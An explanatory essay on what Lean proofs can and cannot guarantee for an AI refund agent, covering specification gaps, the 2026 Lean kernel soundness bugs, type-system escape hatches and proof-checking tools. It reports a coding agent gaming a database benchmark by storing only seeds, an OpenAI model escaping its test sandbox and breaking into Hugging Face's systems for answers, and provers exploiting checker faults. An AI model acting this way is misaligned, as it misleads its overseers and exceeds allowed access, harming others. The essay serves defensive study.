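In principle, a computer could check this by trying every email that fits into the model's context. But if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible emails of 1,000 tokens, and the verifiers that avoid trying every input work only on much smaller networks. The model may also violate the requirement, in which case no proof exists. The shop can instead make the payment code require an `Approval` value, so the sentence can't replace a manager's decision.

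A third obstacle is the lack of an adequate model of the outside world. To enforce the rule "Refund only parcels that didn't arrive", the agent's code needs a definition of arrival. The courier's delivery record isn't enough, because the courier may record a delivery when the parcel is at the wrong door. The shop could add courier errors, thefts and neighbours who take in parcels to its model, but it would still need to know whether it had left anything out.

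*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "model gap" for the difference between the real world and the conditions a proof assumes. It argues that no reasoning within a model can show that this gap is closed, because the question is what the model omits. It contrasts open systems with a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. The circuit has only 65,536 possible input pairs, and its correct output is (*x* + *y*) mod 256, so a proof can cover the whole requirement. Timing and temperature would still need their own requirements and models.

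Finally, some properties have no agreed definition. The shop wants honest replies, but a rule that every sentence must be true would permit the misleading reply "We have passed your complaint to a manager" when the agent knows the manager has left. A rule against statements the agent believes to be false needs a definition of belief for a neural network. A rule that replies must leave customers better informed needs a theory of what customers will infer. Lean can express any of these rules once its terms are defined, but it can't be used to determine which rule captures honesty. Harm and intent raise the same problem.

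Even technical concepts can be somewhat hard to define precisely. Alpern and Schneider wrote that it seems naive to hope to prove their definition of liveness correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined. Clarkson and Schneider found no universally accepted definition of an information-flow policy and formalized several versions of noninterference.

### When the formal statement is wrong

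A statement can be perfectly precise and still differ from what its author meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). With the variables renamed, it is:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This definition compiles and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

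Somebody trying to prove the statement would discover this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. If the shop proves that every approved refund is below a limit, the theorem doesn't cover a refund that skipped approval. Lean will accept the proof, and nothing in the code will look broken.

A correct proof can also accompany a paper without proving the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it released the collection before some of the formalizations were complete. Someone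 who reads only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

Checking the statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistaken list of groups would make the theorem false. A safety specification often lacks this protection. If the shop defines "valid claim" too broadly, proving that its code pays only valid claims may be just as easy.

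Even if the theorem is right, the formal proof may not follow the written argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT-6 a false argument for a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The argument wrongly factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model instead returned a valid proof with the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

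Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. The paper bounds a certain number of derivatives of one function using four more derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem uses five more. The Lean proof establishes the blow-up but doesn't check the paper's argument at that step. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, so no automatic translator can be faithful in every case.

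### The database that didn't store its data

A coding agent can exploit the difference between a specification and what people want. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel et al., 2026) describes a system of agents that writes key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, the system reported a sixfold increase in speed. The new program passed the correctness checks, but a surprised reviewer found a random-number generator in the code that reads data.

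The benchmark generated each value from its key and a small seed. The agent exploited this by writing a program that stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the benchmark read it. A shop that used this program to store its orders would lose them, because orders can't be recalculated from a seed.

Whether a proof would have prevented this depends on its premises. If the theorem had to hold for every value a customer might store, no proof could exist, because there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible 100-byte values but only 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte seeds, too few to recover every value. If the theorem assumed that all values came from the benchmark's generator, a valid proof could exist and the program would still be useless. Krentsel and colleagues therefore fault both the requirements, which omitted the need to preserve arbitrary values, and the test data, which did not resemble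 real data.

In another of Liu and colleagues' runs, the agent removed the hash function that decides where to store each key. This worked only because the keys in the test were consecutive integers. Liu and colleagues point out that if real keys were consecutive too, the developer could add that fact to the specification, and the shortcut would become a legitimate optimization.

A good specification can give agents more freedom. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression library with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data returns the original. Agents repeatedly rewrote the library to make it faster, and developers could accept a change only if the proof still worked. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust library, although other libraries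 were faster. The developers still need benchmarks because the proved property isn't a complete specification. A program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything.

### Can proofs make advanced AI safe?

Some researchers want to prove much more than the correctness of a library. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people should build powerful AI systems that provably meet human requirements, and that nothing else could guarantee control over them. An untrusted AI system could search for the proofs, and a small trusted program would check them, as in proof-carrying code.

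Their answer to learned components is to extract the algorithm that a network has learned and verify that algorithm instead of the network. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned the learned algorithm into Python, and the researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. He also proposes banning artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans the sale of drugs without them.

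In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability. For the refund agent, it might be that, according to the world model, the chance of paying more than $1,000 in unjustified refunds in a day is below one in a million.

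The last condition is the central point of disagreement. If the model's probability for any event differs from the true one by at most δ, then:

P_real(harm) ≤ P_model(harm) + δ

If the proof gives a bound of one in a million but the model's probabilities may be off by one percentage point, the real bound is slightly above 1%. The proof can reduce the one-in-a-million term but not the model's error, δ. Somebody has to estimate δ from observations, and attackers have a reason to look for situations in which the model is wrong.

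Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a prover could derive strong guarantees. He added that even with such rules, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues similarly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biological models some proposals require would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but argues that this can't substitute for work on AI safety, and that developers who built only such tools instead of general AI would not be competitive.

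Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics over the next decade, and adversaries to become much more powerful, so he thought past experience was a poor guide to how hard proofs will be to produce and how much they will be needed.

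Omohundro was right about the effort that proofs would take. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries took only weeks, and according to Lorica, Microsoft researchers were using AI and Lean to verify parts of the company's cryptographic library. But these projects do little to answer Dickson's objection, because they concern software whose inputs and outputs have exact definitions, and none of them needs a model of biology or human behaviour.

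World models have improved, but Krentsel and colleagues point out that a model trained on video and real-world interaction still has to be checked against reality. They want developers to keep correcting both the requirements and the model using evidence from deployment, while people retain authority over consequential decisions, which is a less ambitious goal than proving safety.

An incident from July 2026 offers some support to both sides. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown flaw in a proxy server that was part of its sandbox. It reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. A proof that the model could not escape would have been worthless if it had assumed that the proxy worked correctly. But the proxy had a definite job, and trying to verify it might have exposed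 the flaw.

This suggests using proofs where the relevant part of the world is small, and monitoring the assumptions that connect it to the rest. The shop can prove that its code never pays when the courier's record shows a delivery, then compare a sample of those records with photographs and customers' reports. If the records become less reliable, the theorem will still be true, but the shop should stop letting the agent decline claims based on them.

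## How far can the type checker and the proofs themselves be trusted?

When Lean accepts a proof that no refund exceeds what the customer paid, the shop still relies on Lean and on everything that later runs the code. The trusted computing base of a guarantee consists of all the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold and that the guarantee doesn't itself cover. For the refund agent, it has seven layers:

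| Layer | In the refund agent | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker or kernel | The type checker of Haskell or Scala, or Lean's kernel | Reject every program or proof that breaks the rules |
| Compiler | The software that turns checked code into machine code | Preserve the meaning of the code |
| Runtime | Memory management and arithmetic on large numbers | Store and calculate values correctly |
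| Libraries marked safe by hand | The `Shop` module | Hide `MakeOwnOrder` and look up the right owner |
| Foreign code | A C library that opens attachments | Do only what its declared type allows |
| Operating system and hardware | The server and its sandbox | Keep programs apart and execute instructions correctly |
| Remote services | The order database, payment service and model provider | Return correct records, honour idempotency keys and keep conversations separate |

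Trusting a theorem about numbers requires only a correct kernel and a machine that runs it properly. The claim that the deployed agent obeys the theorem can depend on every row of the table. Developers can sometimes remove one of these dependencies. For example, Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries concern the compiled code, so they rely on a model of the processor but not on the compiler.

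### What the kernel does

Lean tactics are programs and can contain bugs, but each tactic has to produce a complete proof in Lean's core language, and the kernel checks every step of that proof. If a buggy tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, as long as the kernel itself works. Scala and Haskell compilers don't normally pass their results to a small separate checker, so TACIT and ELBA depend on much larger type checkers.

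The failures of 2026 were in the software rather than the logic, but a perfect kernel could still implement an inconsistent logic, in which every statement has a proof. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory, extended with an assumption about infinitely many very large infinite sets, is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves the stronger result that the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers are provable in Lean and in that extended set theory.

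### The kernel bugs of 2026

In May 2026, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero) described AI-written proofs about cryptographic code and argued that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because Lean's kernel checks every proof. Within three months, people working with AI had found several ways to make the kernel accept false proofs.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel checked ordinary definitions and theorems for undefined variables but skipped one kind of definition. The fix came out on July 22 in Lean 4.32.1 (Lean Language Reference, 2026).

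On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, which had no gaps. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to nested inductive types, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a type into a simpler one, but the translation dropped some unused parameters, and the kernel never checked them. Kiran Gopinathan reported the fault on July 28, and the developers had a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the corrected version the same day.

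Gopinathan had reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, the proposition that should have no proof. From `False`, anything follows, including permission to pay any refund:

```lean
def anyRefund (bug : False) (paid amount : Nat) : Refund paid :=
  ⟨amount, bug.elim⟩
```

Given a proof of `False`, this function makes a well-typed refund of $4,000 on a $40 order. Lean removes proofs when it compiles a program, so nothing would stop the payment at run time unless other code compared the two amounts again.

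More bugs followed. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists six actual or possible soundness bugs, including the two from July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes a release eleven days later that fixed two more errors in the kernel's reasoning. In one, the kernel combined the saved results of earlier comparisons, so whether it treated two expressions as equal could depend on what it had compared before. The release also fixed a memory error in the runtime and replaced an old version of a library for large numbers that could miscalculate in rare cases.

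AI-assisted searches also found seven kernel bugs in Rocq. Paulson (2026) writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that several of Rocq's soundness bugs came from kernel code for pattern matching and recursive functions.

### Honest authors and capable searchers

An honest author would have been very unlikely to hit the Collatz bug. The part of Lean that processes ordinary proofs checks the same parameters and reports an error, so only a program that sent a definition straight to the kernel could trigger the bug.

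A model that writes its own proofs may not behave like an honest author. If training rewards it for every accepted proof, or an attacker controls it, a false proof that passes is as useful as a valid one. It can also make far more attempts than a person. If one attempt in a million produces a false proof that the kernel accepts, a person who writes ten proofs will almost certainly never see one, but a model that makes ten million attempts will produce ten on average.

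The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

So far the threat seems to come mostly from people who ask for such proofs. In December 2026, Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions. But Bodla and Yang report that provers have exploited faults in the checkers used to reward them, so the shop shouldn't assume that a model will avoid exploiting a fault. If the refund agent submits each plan with a proof, the checker has to withstand whatever the model produces.

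### Escape hatches

A model may not need a bug, because most typed languages deliberately include ways around their own checks. Programmers need these for fast code, experiments and old libraries. A language for untrusted code has to exclude them, as Scala's safe mode and Safe Haskell do for programs. They fall into five categories:

| Escape hatch | What it does |
|---|---|
| Unsafe casts | Gives a value a type without checking that it fits |
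| Added axioms | Makes a statement available without a proof |
| Options that turn off checks | Lets code through that the checker never examined |
| Native evaluation | Accepts the output of compiled code as evidence in a proof |
| Code that runs at compile time | Can change files or memory before the check is complete |

Added axioms are easy to find because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Most proofs use only three standard ones, so LLMExec would appear as an extra entry in the list for any theorem that relied on it. LeanParanoia, a tool on Lean's package index Reservoir, flags native evaluation and any axiom outside a permitted list.

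Native evaluation runs compiled code, which is much faster than calculating in the kernel, but the proof then also relies on the compiler and runtime. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. While testing a method of code review with GPT-5.6, the security company found a text function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. For the same extreme input, the definition returned an empty string and the compiled code returned the whole text. The researchers used both results to "prove" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. The theorem's list of axioms showed that it depended on native evaluation, so a user who checked the list would have been warned.

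Code that runs at compile time is harder to control. The Lean Language Reference warns that tactics can do anything when they run. Building a malicious proof could compromise the computer, and later checks on that computer would provide little assurance. In a discussion on Lean's chat forum, Adjedj and Ullrich (2023) considered letting users add definitions only through a function that checks them. Ullrich replied that running compile-time code in the same process as the checker is "inherently problematic".

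After the Collatz bug, some people suggested restricting these programs. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could also write compiled proof files directly or alter the computer's memory. He wants the kernel to run in its own process and reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

### Comparator

Comparator is a tool that checks proofs from an untrusted source in this way. The shop writes a file that states the theorem and leaves out the proof. The model returns a second file with the same theorem and a proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool then does the following:

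1. It builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results to a separate format.
2. It checks that the theorem, and every definition its statement uses, is the same in both files.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It sends the model's definitions and proofs to the kernel.

The second step prevents the model from redefining "refund" to make the theorem easier. The sandbox keeps compile-time code away from the shop's files. Comparator still relies on the sandbox, the operating system, the hardware, the kernel and the libraries that the shop's file imports. It also assumes that nobody has already built the model's file outside a sandbox on the same machine, because that build could have altered the shop's statement of the theorem.

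This was enough to stop the first July bug, which could be exploited only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel. It didn't stop the Collatz bug, because the exported proof still contained the parameters that the kernel failed to check.

Comparator also can't check whether a definition is reasonable when the shop leaves it to the model. Suppose the shop lets the model choose the refund limit and asks for a proof that no payment exceeds it. The model could set the limit to a billion dollars and give a valid proof. Comparator's documentation therefore requires that another reviewer, who may be a person, check such tasks.

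### Why two checkers can both be wrong

Comparator can send a proof to a second checker called nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. A false proof then has to pass two programs by different authors. The Lean Kernel Arena tests 36 such checkers, written in languages from Rust to COBOL. Its downloadable test suite has 97 invalid proofs and 140 valid ones. The Arena's developers add newly discovered exploits to the suite, so people writing new checkers can avoid old mistakes.

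Nanoda's record in 2026 shows both the value and the limits of a second checker:

| Fault in Lean | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (Collatz) | Yes, in a week-old version with an unrelated bug |
| Combined comparison results | No |
| Proof mistaken for ordinary data | Yes, because it had a similar fault |
| Memory error in Lean's runtime | No, because it doesn't use that runtime |

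In the first row, somebody had already reported and fixed nanoda's bug, but Kumar's proof was built to include an expression that Lean never checked and the old version of nanoda accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the bug report.

If two checkers each wrongly accepted one faulty proof in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would accept one in a million. That calculation applies to random mistakes, but a searcher can look for one proof that exploits a different bug in each checker, as the Collatz disproof did. Independence is also hard to achieve because developers copy from each other's checkers. Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean, had the Collatz bug too because its author had adapted the faulty part from the official kernel.

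Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth having. On July 30 he wrote that he knew of no case of a second checker catching a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had rejected the proofs that exploited the faults Selsam had found up to then. That answers part of the objection, although it was Selsam's search that discovered the faults.

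Paulson would prefer a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and he argues that a proof assistant should instead derive such types from a few basic principles. A mistake in the derivation then produces an error message, because the kernel still checks every step. But deriving everything takes a lot of work, which Paulson compares to breaking rocks. He recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light with its own proof of correctness, to people who care most about soundness.

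### Checkers that come with proofs

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes three ways to guard against kernel bugs: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Testing is weak because soundness bugs usually occur in cases the developer never thought of. The Lean4Lean checker was meant to provide the other two. It could already check Lean's whole mathematical library, 20% to 50% more slowly than the official kernel, but Carneiro had proved only some of its properties. He also found an error in his earlier proof about Lean's logic, so several results became conjectures again. By the summer of 2026, the verification still didn't cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura thinks finishing it would have exposed the bug.

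Joachim Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote a checker called con-leche and proved it consistent. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they all hold in some set-theoretic model. `False` holds in no model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it if set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. Con-leche is also faster than the official kernel. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people used con-leche to check it.

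This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof. A kernel bug could in theory have let a false proof through, but only if this particular proof relied on it. Because con-leche is a Lean program, faults in Lean's compiler and runtime are a more practical concern. Breitner therefore had AI translate it into Rust and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Rust's compiler is unlikely to share a fault with Lean's, so running both checkers protects well against such faults.

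Lean now includes a command that rechecks a project in a sandbox with the official kernel and four others, including nanoda, con-leche and con-ron. De Moura says this doesn't scale to the largest AI-written proofs, which run to tens of millions of lines. The refund agent's proofs are short enough that this shouldn't be a problem.

### Bugs around verified code

A program with a correct proof can also run on a faulty runtime. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt in April 2026 to break lean-zip, the verified compression library. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then asked it to find vulnerabilities. Claude ran 16 fuzz-testing programs for about 19 hours and wrote 48 test files based on known kinds of attack.

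In 105,823,818 runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

- **A buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.** When a program requested an enormous amount of memory, the calculated size wrapped around to a small number. The runtime reserved too little space and could write past the end of it. Every version of Lean 4 had this fault.
- **A denial of service in lean-zip's archive parser.** The parser believed the file size stated in a ZIP header and tried to reserve that much memory, so a 156-byte file could crash the program. Nobody had proved anything about the parser.

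The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records the fix for the first bug. The runtime now reports that it is out of memory.

Earlier studies found the same pattern. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers, including the partly verified CompCert, on randomly generated programs. They found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimizations. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about, for example, the network or the file system. The others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

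The refund agent has many such boundaries. If it opens customers' attachments with lean-zip, the theorem guarantees that data is unchanged after being compressed and decompressed, but a customer could still crash the agent with a malformed archive.

### A flawed checker or none

The kernel bugs are a reason for caution, but without a checker, the shop would have only tests and human review. A searcher that can find a rare fault in a kernel can probably find ordinary bugs in unverified payment code more easily.

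There is little evidence on how often checked results turn out to be wrong. Xena reports that OpenAI has retracted three of its 722 mathematics papers because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, while about 45% of all the papers did. But even if Lean code made no difference, three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in six.

A flawed checker can do harm if the shop removes other protections because it has a proof. Comparing the refund with the amount paid takes one line of code, so the payment code should repeat that comparison at run time even if Lean has accepted a proof. The shop should also run the model's code in a sandbox and keep its daily limit in a separate database. An attacker would then have to exploit several faults to steal a large sum.

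The shop can also store the proof for each plan and recheck it when developers fix a bug in a kernel. After the Collatz bug was fixed, rechecking would have identified any payment that relied on a false proof, although the money would already have been sent.
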